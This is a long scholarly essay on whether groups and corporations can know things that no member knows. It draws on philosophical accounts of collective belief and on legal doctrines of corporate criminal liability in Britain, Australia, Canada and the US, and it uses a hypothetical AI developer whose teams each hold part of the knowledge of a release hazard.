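Gilbert argued in *Modelling collective belief* (1987) that summative accounts miss what people usually mean when they say that a group believes something. She proposed that a group believes something if its members jointly accept it as the group's view. In her later wording, from *Belief and acceptance as features of groups* (2002), the members are "jointly committed" to believe it "as a body".

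Explaining group belief by joint commitment is attractive because it shows how a jury can have a view that no juror shares. In an example Lackey discusses, every juror has heard from a reliable source that the defendant fled the scene with blood on his clothes, but the judge has excluded this as hearsay. The jurors together accept only the admissible evidence and conclude that he is innocent, although each privately thinks he is guilty.

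Other philosophers doubt that such a commitment amounts to belief. In *Collective belief and acceptance*, Wray (2001) points out that a group adopts its official view as a means to its goals, whereas people don't normally choose beliefs for their usefulness. If we treated these views as beliefs, groups would often appear to change their minds for irrelevant reasons. Gilbert replied in 2002, partly by pointing out that her critics had assumed a particular method of arriving at an account of belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) traces some of the doubt to Gilbert's description of a joint commitment as a commitment to *doing* something as a body, since believing does not seem to be something one does.

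Connecting joint acceptance to a group's goals causes a practical problem when the group is a company. Lackey imagines that everyone at the tobacco company Philip Morris knows the research linking smoking to lung cancer and privately thinks it is a reason for warning labels, but none of them will accept it as a reason for the company because of the money and legal risk involved. On the joint-acceptance account, the company has no reason to print the warnings. It might even be justified in believing that smoking is harmless, if the only studies its members jointly accepted were small and included no one who fell ill. Lackey calls this result absurd and concludes that a group cannot choose what evidence it has. A legal rule based on joint acceptance would protect executives who all knew about a danger and agreed never to put it in the minutes.

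According to a related account by Frederick Schmitt, a group can know a fact that no member knows if the fact follows from a reason that every member would accept as the group's. Diamantis objects that a company of 100,000 people may have no such reason, and that it could avoid knowing anything technical by hiring one untrained summer intern who could not follow the argument.

Gilbert's account supports the moderate claim but not the radical one, because people cannot jointly commit to a view that none of them has considered. The three teams have made no commitment about the hazard. On Gilbert's account, the company would believe the release was safe if the developer's staff had agreed to stand behind an announcement that it was.

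### A conclusion that every director rejects

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit start their theory from the procedures groups use to reach decisions. As Habgood-Coote explains in *Group Knowledge, Questions, and the Division of Epistemic Labour*, an institution's structure fixes a rule that turns the members' individual judgments into a position for the group.

The choice of rule can matter a great deal. Suppose the AI developer has a board of three directors. A release is hazardous only if three premises are true: the model can do the dangerous task with the tool, the tool ships on Monday, and the filter misses the tool. Each director rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two.

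| | The model can do the task with the tool | The tool ships on Monday | The filter misses the tool | The release is hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote only on whether the release is hazardous, they unanimously vote no. Under a premise-based procedure, they vote on the three premises, each of which passes by two to one, and the board adopts the conclusion that follows from them. The board therefore holds that the release is hazardous, although all three directors think it isn't. The board could not adopt the majority view on all four questions, because those views contradict each other.

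Voting on the premises can be more reliable than voting directly on the hazard. On List's approach, whether a group's position amounts to knowledge depends on how reliable its procedure is, which depends on both the voting rule and the individuals. Suppose the hazard is real and each of the three directors has an 80% chance of being right about each premise, independently of the others and of the other premises. The chance that the majority is right about a given premise is 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or 89.6%, and the chance that it is right about all three is 0.896³, or about 72%. A director voting directly on the hazard will recognize it only by getting all three premises right, which happens 51.2% of the time, so a majority will recognize it about 52% of the time.

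The premise-based procedure also produces more false alarms. If exactly one of the premises is false, the board will wrongly declare a hazard about 8.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% if the directors vote on the conclusion. A company that considers a dangerous release worse than a delayed one might reasonably accept the extra false alarms.

List also described a version for groups that divide up their work, in which separate subgroups decide the premises and the procedure combines their answers. This would suit the AI developer well. If the evaluation, product and safeguards teams were each right 95% of the time about their own subject, and their errors were independent, all three would be right about 86% of the time.

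But the developer had no such procedure, so on this approach it has no position on the hazard. The board, by contrast, voted on its questions and applied a rule to the results. Each director knows what the board concluded and could report it to a regulator while disagreeing with it. The voting example therefore shows that a group can take a view its members reject, but not that it can take a view merely because its members have the information needed to form one.

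### Ships and scientists

Other philosophers think that a group's knowledge depends less on its members' attitudes than on how the group handles information. A common example comes from Edwin Hutchins's 1995 book *Cognition in the Wild*, which describes how the navigation team of the US Navy ship *Palau* worked out the ship's position in San Diego harbour. Each member supplied some of the information. Hiller and Randall describe the crew as knowing where the ship was although no individual did.

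That description may go too far. Sailors who navigate by landmarks usually plot several bearings on a chart, and whoever draws the lines can see where they cross. The example is better evidence that a crew can find out what no sailor could alone than that a ship can know its position when nobody on board does. The crew also had a practised routine for combining its readings, which the three teams lacked.

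Alexander Bird's account of "social knowing", from 2010, gives more general conditions. As Hiller and Randall report them, a group that knows things has three features:

- It characteristically produces statements.
- It has mechanisms that make those statements more likely to be true.
- The statements feed into its actions or its further thinking.

In *When is There a Group that Knows?*, Bird draws on sociology and on studies of how teams share mental work to ask when individuals form more than a collection of people. The scientific community, for instance, publishes articles, uses peer review to filter out mistakes, and relies on the results in later research and policy. An AI developer, whose teams depend on each other's work, would probably be such a group too.

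Bird argues that a group's knowledge does not depend only on what is in its members' minds. Povich's *Social Knowledge and Supervenience Revisited* retells Bird's example of two scientists. Dr Q makes a discovery but hides it and dies. Dr N publishes hers in a reputable journal, but after her death everyone forgets it. No living scientist knows either result. Bird thinks the scientific community still knows what Dr N found, because other scientists can look it up, but never knew what Dr Q found.

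Even if Bird is right about Dr N, it does not follow that the AI developer knows of the hazard. Dr N had worked out her conclusion and published it, while the developer's files contain only the three facts from which somebody could have worked out the hazard. LSE's *Who Knows?* gives a closer comparison, in which a research team tries to establish whether parallel universes exist. A physicist defends an interpretation of the physics, and a mathematician proves that there are parallel universes if that interpretation is correct. The two never discuss their work. An assistant who understands neither part inserts the results into a prepared draft and publishes it. The example is meant to show that the team knows that parallel universes exist, although nobody on it does.

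In that example, the prepared draft combines the results. Without it, the physicist and the mathematician would be in the same position as the three teams. *Nonreductive Group Knowledge Revisited* (2022), also by Kallestrup, takes a position between Bird's and Lackey's, on which some of a group's knowledge cannot be reduced to what its members know but still depends on those members.

### Dividing up a question

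Habgood-Coote's account is the most promising for a prosecutor, because it does not require anyone to have combined the facts. In one example, a rowing club holds a party. Each member stays in one room all evening and remembers everyone who came in. Every guest visits at least one room, but there is no room that all of them visit. It seems natural to say that the club knows who came, although no member has the full list. If the police wanted the names, it would make sense to question the club.

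People do say that a group knows how to do something that no single member knows how to do. In a 2014 survey by Jenkins and colleagues, 116 participants read about specialists who together built a space shuttle, though each understood only one part of the job. Habgood-Coote calculated participants' average agreement with three statements about this story, on a scale from 1 to 7. It was 6.48 that the group knew how to build the shuttle, 3.10 that some member knew how, and 1.68 that every member did. However, the survey concerned a skill that the group had successfully used, and participants might have answered differently about a danger that nobody noticed.

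On Habgood-Coote's account, a group can know the answer to a question if its members know partial answers that combine into a complete one. The members' knowledge must also make the complete answer available for the group to act on. Without this requirement, the account would imply that NASA knows where one of its employees left her keys.

A string quartet illustrates why a group may not know how to do something even when its members have all the relevant knowledge between them. The viola player and the cellist have learned their parts of a Mozart quartet by heart. The first violinist has learned both violin parts, and the second violinist has learned neither. Between them they know every note, but they can't perform the piece because nobody can play both violin parts at once. Habgood-Coote concludes that the quartet does not know how to play it from memory. The answer might be different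 for a recording, because the first violinist could record the two parts separately.

The AI developer's three teams each know part of the answer to what users will be able to do on Monday, and together they have the complete answer. Whether the company can act on it depends on how releases work there. Habgood-Coote's definition depends on how a group would act in normal conditions if it followed its own constitution. If the developer's rules require a reviewer to compare all three teams' notes before every release, and somebody skipped the review this time, the definition seems to imply that the company knew of the hazard. If no rule or practice would ever have brought the notes together, the company did not know.

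Habgood-Coote's discussion of the September 11 attacks fits awkwardly with this account. Samuel Berger, a former national security adviser, told the commission investigating the attacks that the FBI "didn't know what it did know" about the attackers' flight training. Habgood-Coote takes this to mean that the FBI collectively knew the attackers were a threat but did not realise that it knew. But if the bureau's ordinary procedures kept the information apart, it could no more act on the combined facts than the quartet could perform. Calling this knowledge would fit the account only if the bureau's own rules had required staff to share their information.

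The account is also useful for describing ignorance. Habgood-Coote derives four ways in which a group can be ignorant of something:

- Its members do not know the partial answers, as when nobody has tested the model with the tool.
- They know some partial answers, but these do not add up to the conclusion.
- The answers add up, but the group cannot act on the result.
- The group can act on the result, but not because of what its members know, as when a spokesperson makes a lucky guess.

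If the developer has no review, it is ignorant because it cannot act on what its teams' facts imply together. That is a different problem from not having the facts, and a company would need a different remedy for each. More testing would help in the first case on the list but not in the third.

### Lackey's objections

Lackey thinks that accounts like Bird's separate knowledge from action. Many philosophers accept that if you know something, it is rational for you to act as if it were true. A group can act only through its members. Lackey argues that if none of them is aware of Dr N's discovery, it would be irrational for them to approve a drug that depends on it, so the scientific community cannot know it.

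Lackey gives an example, adapted from one by Deborah Tollefsen, of a United Nations commission whose 47 members separately enter population data into a computer. The computer calculates that the birth rate of Latinos in the United States is rising and automatically sends this result to the *New York Times*, which reports it as the commission's finding. No member knows about the result. Lackey doubts that the automatic message is an action of the commission, any more than an elevator acts when its door opens. If the members then had to vote on extra funding for programmes for Latinos, they would vote no, because they would know of no reason for it.

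Povich replies that acting on knowledge differs from happening to act in accordance with it. Someone who knows a fact but asserts it for an unrelated reason is not acting on that knowledge. Similarly, scientists who approved a drug without using Dr N's article would just be lucky. But suppose one reliable program searched old journals for sound results, another used them to recommend drugs, and an official clicked a button to approve each recommendation. Dr N's discovery would then influence what the community did, even if nobody was aware of it.

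Hiller and Randall add that both people and groups can use their knowledge only in suitable circumstances. A person caught off guard may give the wrong answer to a question and still know the right one. The UN commission could decide in advance to vote for the funding if its computer found a rising birth rate. An intern who had never seen the data could then cast the vote, and the computer's finding would explain why the commission voted yes.

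These replies make it plausible that some groups can know what no member is aware of. But each reply adds something that links the information to a decision, such as a program that recommends drugs or a rule about how to vote. The AI developer has nothing that links the three facts to its decision to release the model, so Lackey's objection still applies to it.

A second objection concerns a group whose members come to believe the opposite of what it supposedly knows. Suppose most scientists become convinced that Dr N's conclusion is false, say so at conferences, and approve drugs accordingly. Lackey argues that the community's new belief should defeat any claim that it knows what Dr N found. Povich suggests that the finding might instead undermine the scientists' belief, because it is true, reliable and easily accessible. This reply is less convincing for a company, because it would mean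 that a firm knew its product was dangerous because of one forgotten report, even though every manager sincerely believed the product was safe. Many people would blame the firm, but more naturally for forgetting the report than for knowing about the danger.

### The missing child

Lackey's third objection is that Bird's account cannot distinguish what a group knows from what it should have known. If I give you an envelope and good reason to open it, and you don't, I can blame you for not knowing what is inside. But if access to information were enough for knowledge, you would already know what is inside.

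Lackey's example for groups closely resembles the case of the three teams. One Chicago police officer knows a seven-year-old, Jimmy Smith, is missing. A second lives next door to the family and saw the boy leave home that morning in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt, but doesn't know he is missing. A third, patrolling a park in the next neighbourhood, saw a child of about that age in a Frida Kahlo T-shirt walking with a man. Lackey takes Bird's account to imply that the police department knows the child in the park was probably Jimmy. She thinks this is wrong, and that it is unsurprising that no officer stepped in.

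Hiller and Randall defend a version of Bird's account, but they agree that the department does not know. They compare it with a person who has learned three facts but not yet drawn the conclusion. In their view, a group knows something only if its structure is meant to find out things of that kind and is working properly. They note that Bird came close to this view by the end of his article, where he wrote that accessibility is only how knowledge usually comes to affect a group's decisions.

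Hiller and Randall then change the story so that every officer has to send reports to a central computer, which compares them, switches on a light and prints a page when it has enough information about a missing child. They think the department knows about Jimmy once the page comes out, even if the only person to touch it is a clerk who delivers it to the mayor without reading it. If the computer had broken down without anyone noticing, the department would not have known, although every officer would have had exactly the same thoughts.

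Hiller and Randall appear to disagree with Habgood-Coote about whether a company knows something when its system for sharing information fails on a particular day. Suppose the developer's safeguards team wrote to the other two on Friday, as its rules required, but the mail server lost the message. Habgood-Coote asks what the company would do when following its rules, so it may count as knowing. On Hiller and Randall's account, it does not know, because the system was not working. Their answer is closer to how we treat individuals, since someone who never receives a letter does not know what it said.

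How quickly a group must process information also depends on its purpose. Scientists publish and index results so that others can find them years later. Police officers looking for a missing child have to act within hours, so a clue in an old file that nobody routinely searches is not part of what the department knows. An AI developer preparing for a Monday release is more like the police, because it also has to act soon.

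Hiller and Randall think the police department should probably be held responsible for not knowing, because finding missing children is part of its job and it had no working way to combine its officers' reports. The same reasoning, applied to the AI developer, supports a charge that it ought to have known about the hazard, which is negligence rather than knowledge.

### Whether a company has a mind at all

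All these accounts require that groups can really have beliefs or knowledge. Some philosophers deny this, as *Belief, Acceptance, What happens in Groups* acknowledges. One reason for doubt is that, on L. Jonathan Cohen's view, believing something involves a disposition to feel that it is true, and corporations don't feel anything. Another is that we can often explain what a company does by describing what its employees think and how they are organized, without supposing that the company has a mind of its own. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a sceptical position, instrumentalism, on which talk of group beliefs is a useful fiction or metaphor.

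Lackey's main argument against the sceptics starts from the premise that lying requires at least saying something one believes to be false. *The Epistemology of Groups*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, summarizes her as reasoning that if Philip Morris lied about the safety of cigarettes, the company must have had beliefs. A sceptic could answer that its executives lied, and that we attribute the lie to the company because they were speaking for it. This answer works well when some executive knew the truth. When no individual did, the sceptic has to say that there was no lie, as most American courts have said in fraud cases.

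Diamantis largely sets the philosophical dispute aside. Psychologists have found that people, including children, perceive some groups as single entities, and more readily attribute intentions and guilt to groups that seem more unified. Diamantis argues that criminal law should roughly follow these intuitions if it is to give corporations what people think they deserve. This is a reason for the law to speak of corporate knowledge, but it is not evidence that corporations have minds, because people could be mistaken when they perceive a company as a single agent.

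A sceptic about group belief need not favour acquittal. American statutes already define a "person" to include corporations without implying that corporations are human. A legislature could likewise provide that a company "knows" whatever follows from its employees' knowledge. The sceptic would treat this as a rule for assigning liability, which would have to be defended by its fairness or its effects on companies' behaviour. The sceptic would object that the First Circuit skipped that defence in the Bank of New England case by presenting the sum of the employees' knowledge as a fact about what the corporation knew.

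### What the developer would need in order to know

The accounts disagree less about the three teams than about what would have to change before the company knew of the hazard.

| Account | What would have to be true of the AI developer |
|---|---|
| Summative | Enough employees, or enough of those with authority, believe that there is a hazard |
| Lackey | Some of those with authority believe it for good reasons, and their reasons fit together |
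| Gilbert | The members have considered the hazard and jointly committed themselves to the view that it exists |
| List and Pettit | A procedure has turned the teams' answers into a position that the company treats as its own |
| Bird | A reliable process has produced the conclusion, and the conclusion can influence the release |
| Hiller and Randall | A system meant to catch such hazards has combined the facts and was working at the time |
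| Habgood-Coote | The company would act on the combined facts if it followed its own rules in normal conditions |

On the summative accounts and on Lackey's and Gilbert's, a company can know of a hazard only if somebody has already thought of it. On the other four, the company could know of a hazard that no employee had worked out from the facts. On List and Pettit's account, this could happen only if the procedure ran without anyone noticing its result, for instance inside a computer. Bird's account and Hiller and Randall's also require that something has combined the facts. Habgood-Coote's is the only account on which the company might know of the hazard when nothing had combined them, and then only because the company's own rules would normally have done so.

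Diamantis's middle course goes further, since it does not require the company to have had any such rule. Courts would consider the cost of putting the facts together and what comparable firms would have done. If other developers routinely checked new tools against their filters at little cost, a court could find that this developer knew of the hazard. Diamantis compares this use of other firms as a benchmark to the law's standard of reasonable conduct. That similarity is a weakness, because the law defines negligence as failing to notice what a reasonable person would have noticed.

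The accounts that require a working system have the opposite difficulty, because they give a developer a reason not to build one. On these accounts, a developer that builds software to compare its teams' findings and then ignores the result knows of the hazard, while a developer that builds nothing does not. Hiller and Randall answer that a group can be accountable for failing to know. That would remove the advantage of building nothing, but only under a law that punishes the failure itself.

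## Blaming the organization's design instead of adding up minds

Some laws punish a company for organizing its work so badly that nobody notices a danger. The prosecution has to prove fault in the company's structure, policies or culture, but doesn't have to find an employee who knew of the danger. Britain adopted such a law after English courts had repeatedly refused to add together the failings of a transport company's staff.

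### The open bow doors

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, and the ship capsized within minutes. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (1987) puts the number of deaths at 193, five more than the official inquiry had confirmed.

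The assistant bosun, whose job was to close the doors, was asleep in his cabin. The bosun was the last man on the car deck, but he had never considered closing the doors part of his duties. The chief officer was supposed to make sure they were closed, but he thought he saw the assistant bosun coming and went up to the bridge, where he also had to be before the ship sailed. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge. Nobody had to report that they were closed, and he assumed the ship was ready unless told otherwise.

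Information was also split between the ships and the managers ashore. The company's ferries had gone to sea with open doors at least five times before. Managers knew about some of these incidents but had not told the other captains. In 1985 a captain whose ship had once sailed with its doors open asked for warning lights on the bridge. One manager replied by asking whether the crew needed an indicator to tell them if the man responsible was "awake and sober". The company fitted the lights to its other ships within days of the disaster.

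Mr Justice Sheen, who led the inquiry, blamed everyone in management, including the directors. He wrote that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. The disaster was only partly a case of facts scattered among employees. Nobody on the bridge knew the doors were open that night, but managers had known for years that this could happen, and they had turned down a cheap way of telling the captain.

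### Why English courts would not add up the failings

For manslaughter, English judges used a narrower rule than respondeat superior. Under this rule, the identification principle, a company was guilty only if somebody senior enough to embody it was guilty. In the *Spooner* case, which victims' relatives brought over the inquest into the ferry deaths, Lord Justice Bingham was prepared to accept that a company could commit manslaughter. But he said the case against one person "cannot be fortified by evidence against another defendant", and that the case against a company had to show the guilt of the company as such.

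Prosecutors charged the ferry company, by then part of P&O, and seven individuals. In October 1990 Mr Justice Turner told the jury to acquit the company and five of the individuals. None of the managers whose guilt could count as the company's had a case to answer, and he would not combine their separate faults.

The evidence was also weak on whether the risk would have been obvious to a prudent mariner, which recklessness then required. The company's captains testified that it had never occurred to them that a ship might sail with its doors open. Witnesses from other shipping lines described the precautions they took, but did not say that P&O's system was obviously dangerous. Adding the managers' faults together might not have changed the result, because the prosecution would still have had to prove that the risk was obvious.

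The victims' families pointed out that a board could protect itself under the identification principle by making no director responsible for safety. The principle also favoured large companies. The first English company convicted of manslaughter, in 1994, was a small one whose managing director ran everything, so his guilt was enough to convict the company.

The question arose again after a train crash at Southall, in west London, in September 1997. According to the Court of Appeal in *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), a high-speed train passed two warning signals and hit a freight train, killing seven people and injuring 151. Two safety devices on the high-speed train could have prevented the crash, but both were switched off, and the driver was alone in the cab.

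Lawyers for the Attorney General argued that the train company had a duty of its own to run a safe system. As a fallback, they suggested that a series of minor management failures could together amount to gross negligence. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments. It agreed that gross negligence does not require evidence of anyone's state of mind, but held that an identified individual must still have been grossly negligent. It left any change in the law to Parliament, which had received a draft bill from the Law Commission, the official law-reform body, almost four years earlier.

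This refusal is stricter than the one in the Massachusetts nursing-home case. The Massachusetts judges would not combine several people's carelessness into recklessness, which is a worse state of mind. The Southall prosecutors wanted only to combine several small failures into a large one of the same kind, which is much easier to justify because a train with two disabled safety devices and a lone driver is more dangerous than a train with only one of these problems.

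Adding up the failings of senior officers has practical drawbacks. A court would still have to investigate what each officer did and believed, and it could not reach a conclusion if their beliefs differed. Often this investigation is unnecessary because the company's failure is obvious. The Southall company pleaded guilty to a separate safety offence and paid a £1.5 million fine for what the trial judge called "a serious fault of senior management", which he could say without finding a particular manager guilty.

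English law is more flexible when a statute creates the duty. In the *Meridian* case of 1995, an investment manager bought a large shareholding for his firm without his board's knowledge, and the firm failed to make the disclosure the law required. Lord Hoffmann treated the manager's knowledge as the firm's, because otherwise the disclosure rule would have been useless. He called this a question of "construction rather than metaphysics", meaning that judges should ask what the statute is for rather than whether companies have minds. But the manager knew everything that mattered, so the case did not involve pooling.

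### Corporate manslaughter since 2007

The UK Parliament's *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007* (2007) replaced the search for a guilty individual with a test of how the organization was run. The prosecution has to prove three things:

- The organization owed the dead person a duty of care.
- The way it managed or organized its activities caused the death and was a gross breach of that duty, falling "far below what can reasonably be expected".
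- The part that senior management played in this was a substantial element of the breach.

Senior managers here are people with significant roles in deciding how to run all or a substantial part of the organization's activities, or in running them. The jury must consider whether the organization broke health and safety law, how serious the breach was, and how great a risk of death it posed. It may also consider "attitudes, policies, systems or accepted practices" that were likely to have encouraged the failure or produced tolerance of it. A court can impose an unlimited fine on a convicted organization and order it to correct the policies and practices that led to the death.

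According to the official *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 Explanatory Notes* (2007), liability no longer depends on the guilt of one or more individuals. If the *Herald* had sunk after the Act came into force, a jury could have considered together the rule that let the captain assume the doors were closed, the mockery of the request for lights and the failure to tell other captains about earlier incidents.

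Prosecutors have mostly used the Act against smaller firms. The first conviction, in 2011, was of Cotswold Geotechnical, a company with eight employees, after a trench collapsed on a young geologist. Judge Gilbart's sentencing remarks (2012) in *Regina v Lion Steel Equipment Limited* describe how Steven Berry went onto a factory roof to repair a leak and fell about 13 metres through a skylight. The company pleaded guilty, and the judge fined it £480,000.

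The law firm Michelmores doubts that the Act's drafters had such cases in mind. In a small business, the person supervising a dangerous job may also count as senior management, so a failure of everyday supervision can become corporate manslaughter. But in a large company, several layers of management may separate the accident from anyone senior. The senior management requirement therefore preserves some of the advantage large companies had under the old rule.

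Parliament meant the 2007 Act to punish gross negligence, and a person who kills through gross negligence is also guilty of manslaughter. The Act does not treat the company as having known anything, so it does not help a prosecutor whose case depends on the company's knowledge. It also applies only when somebody has died.

More recent British law combines the two approaches. Since December 2023, an organization has been guilty of an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, if a senior manager commits it while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority. The government's Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 proposed to extend this to all crimes. The rule covers more junior managers than the identification principle did, but one manager still has to commit the whole offence, so it does not cover cases where knowledge of the facts is divided among several managers. A separate offence,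 in force since September 2025, is closer to a test of the organization's design. A large organization is liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud for its benefit, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent this. The prosecution must still prove that an employee or associate committed fraud.

### Australian and Canadian law

Australia's federal Criminal Code of 1995 has one rule for negligence and another for intention, knowledge and recklessness. If an offence requires only negligence, a court can judge the company's conduct as a whole by "aggregating the conduct of any number of its employees, agents or officers", even if none of them was negligent individually. The prosecution may rely on a failure to provide "adequate systems for conveying relevant information to relevant persons", which describes almost exactly the case where employees each know part of a hazard but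 nobody puts the parts together. Conduct is negligent under the code only if it falls so far short of reasonable care, and creates so high a risk, that it merits criminal punishment.

For the more serious states of mind, the prosecution must prove that the company authorized or permitted the offence, at least tacitly. It can do so by showing that the company's culture "directed, encouraged, tolerated or led to" the breach, or that the company failed to create and maintain a culture that required compliance. Culture here includes attitudes, policies, rules and practices throughout the company or in the part where the offence took place.

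Proof that a company encouraged or tolerated lawbreaking is good evidence that it was at fault in much the same way as an intentional wrongdoer. Its failure to create a culture of compliance is more doubtful evidence of this. A company might fail because its managers were lazy or had never thought about the rule in question, and in that case treating the failure as intention or knowledge punishes negligence under another name. Courts have had few chances to limit the provision, since prosecutors have rarely relied on it. The Australian parliament has also excluded some important statutes from its scope, including the country's competition law.

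Australian judges have been cautious about pooling employees' knowledge in civil cases. In *Commonwealth Bank of Australia v Kojic* (2016), a trial judge had combined what two bank officers knew and found that the bank had acted unconscionably, which roughly means exploiting customers in a way that offends conscience. Three Federal Court judges reversed the finding. Neither officer had acted unconscionably, and the judges did not accept that combining the officers' knowledge was enough to show that the bank had. They did not rule out pooling in other cases.

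Elise Bant, a law professor at the University of Western Australia, looks for a company's state of mind in its systems. Under her theory of systems intentionality, the policies and processes a company adopts and keeps using reveal what it intends. Suppose a bank's software keeps charging fees to customers the bank has recorded as dead. Perhaps no employee decided to overcharge them, but the bank chose the process and continues to run it.

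Judges of the High Court of Australia supported Bant's theory in *Productivity Partners* (2024). A private college had removed two enrolment checks that helped protect people from recruiters who signed them up for unsuitable courses and large government loans. The court upheld the finding that the college had acted unconscionably. But senior managers had known of the risk when they removed the checks, so the court did not have to infer the college's knowledge from its systems alone.

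Systems intentionality answers the negligence objection well when a company operates a process that regularly does harm, because the company is doing something and could stop. It works less well when the fault is a missing process. Two departments may have no way of sharing information because an executive decided against one, or because nobody ever thought of it. The gap reveals something like an intention only in the first case.

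Canada changed its Criminal Code in 2004, twelve years after an explosion at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia killed 26 miners. Under section 22.1, which covers negligence offences, a court can treat the conduct of two or more of an organization's representatives as one person's. The prosecution must also prove that the responsible senior officer, or the senior officers collectively, departed markedly from the care that could reasonably be expected to prevent the offence. Crimes that require knowledge or intent fall under a separate section, which still requires a senior officer to have had a guilty mind.

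### What a board has to arrange to hear

American company law addresses the same problem through directors' duties. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to serious risks, and then to monitor it. This duty of oversight dates from a 1996 decision about the health-care company Caremark. Directors owe it to the company, and may have to compensate the company for its losses if they neglect it.

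In 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell Creameries caused an outbreak of listeria, a bacterial infection, that killed three people. The company recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. A stockholder sued the directors. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court had to decide whether the allegations, if true, were enough for the suit to proceed.

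The stockholder alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination in the years before the outbreak, but that the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. The board had no committee responsible for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no procedure that required managers to report such problems. The directors replied that the company followed food-safety regulations and that managers told the board about operations in general. The court thought this was not enough because food safety was essential to a company that made only ice cream, and the directors had allegedly made no effort to ensure that they would hear about it. The case settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true.

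Directors breach this duty only through bad faith, not mere negligence. They must have made no real attempt at oversight or consciously ignored warnings. This standard protects directors who set up a poor reporting system but meant it to work. It also limits what the duty can do about scattered facts, because a board may receive regular reports from every department and never learn that two of them contain halves of the same problem. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware judge ruled that senior officers also have a duty of oversight, including a duty to pass serious warnings upward.

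The plaintiff also treats the board's ignorance as the directors' failure, without claiming that they knew about the listeria. Whether Blue Bell knew is a separate question that is easy to answer under American criminal law, because managers had allegedly received the test results.

### How far the conclusion was from the facts

The middle course that Diamantis proposes is a functional test, which keeps the word "knowledge" but makes its application to companies depend on their information systems. Under it, a company knows whatever any employee knows within the scope of the job, along with any conclusion that is not too distant from what its employees know. Two variables determine the distance:

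- Effort is what it would have cost the company to design, set up and run a system that put some employee in a position to know the conclusion.
- Obviousness is the proportion of comparable companies with systems that would have done so.

The conclusion is more distant if it takes more effort to reach, and closer if it is more obvious. Courts would choose the comparable companies by features such as size, industry and complexity, and would hear expert witnesses on both effort and obviousness. Policymakers would set the distance beyond which a company does not count as knowing.

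Diamantis illustrates the problem with a bank. A customer withdraws $5,500 in cash at one branch and another $5,500 at a second branch. Each teller knows about one withdrawal, and a third employee knows that the bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. The withdrawals total $11,000, so the bank must file a report. But combining what the three employees know does not quite establish this, because none of them knows that the same person made both withdrawals. The bank would also have to match its records.

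How hard that is depends on what the customer did. The figures below are invented, and assume that there are twenty comparable banks.

| How the customer withdrew the money | What the bank would need to connect the withdrawals | Comparable banks that have it | Likely result on the functional test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one account | Software that totals each account's daily withdrawals, at $20,000 a year | 19 | The bank knew |
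| From two accounts with the same name and address | Software that matches customers' details, at $60,000 a year | 12 | The bank did not know, but may have been negligent |
| From two accounts in false names | Staff who compare camera recordings from every branch, at $5 million a year | None | The bank did not know |

The second row shows how Diamantis tries to keep knowledge separate from negligence. A conclusion is obvious only if well over half of comparable companies would have reached it, whereas what most companies do may be enough to settle what is reasonable. Reaching the conclusion must also take very little effort, not just a reasonable amount. Diamantis cites the legal scholar Warren Seavey's argument about a student who goes through medical school but is too lazy or stupid to become a doctor. If the law attributed to people whatever they could have learned with reasonable effort,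 this student would be responsible for life for knowing what an average doctor knows.

These limits would protect many careless companies from conviction for a knowing crime. In the first row, nobody at the bank believed that it had to file a report. The bank's fault was lacking cheap software that nearly all its competitors used, which makes its negligence worse but doesn't turn it into knowledge. British and Canadian law would treat that failure as a gross or marked departure from proper care.

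Diamantis can correctly reply that courts face the same difficulty with individuals, who draw only some of the conclusions that follow from what they know. But when a jury decides that a person must have seen an obvious conclusion, it normally infers that the person actually saw it. On the functional test, a company would count as knowing even if the prosecution conceded that nobody had seen the conclusion. The test would therefore treat companies more harshly than people, and its defenders need to justify this harsher treatment by its effects on companies' behaviour.

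The strongest argument for this approach is its effect on incentives. A company could no longer benefit from keeping facts apart if it could connect them cheaply and its competitors already did. As software made it cheaper to connect records, companies would automatically become responsible for knowing more. Diamantis also expects that regulators could raise the standard by encouraging firms to adopt better systems.

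Diamantis notes that a company with poor compliance systems and inexperienced staff would have to spend more to reach a given conclusion. Because the test as stated measures distance by effort, the conclusion would count as more distant, and years of neglect would help the company's defence. Courts could avoid this by measuring what a company that had maintained its systems normally would have to spend. But that would replace the company-specific measure Diamantis intends and bring the test closer to a standard based on what a reasonable company would have done.

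Comparing a company with its competitors can excuse it when the whole industry is careless. If no ferry line had checked its doors, a ferry company could argue that the danger was not obvious. In the P&O case, other lines did take precautions, which would count against P&O on the functional test even though witnesses from those lines declined to criticize it. Under the 2007 Act, a jury can convict a company for falling far below what could reasonably be expected of it, whatever its competitors did.

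Applying the test would also be expensive and uncertain, as Diamantis admits. A single expert witness can cost more than $100,000, and companies could not easily predict where a court would set the limit. Diamantis thinks the test is worth these drawbacks because existing rules either let companies off too easily or push them to overspend on compliance. That may be so, but uncertainty is more serious in criminal law than in other fields, because a company should be able to tell in advance whether it is committing a crime.

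### The firm as a thermostat

In *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, Elliott gives up on the idea that companies have minds. Elliott draws on management cybernetics, the study of how large organizations regulate themselves, which the British academic Stafford Beer founded. Researchers in this field treat each part of an organization as a black box, looking at what goes in and what comes out without trying to work out its motives.

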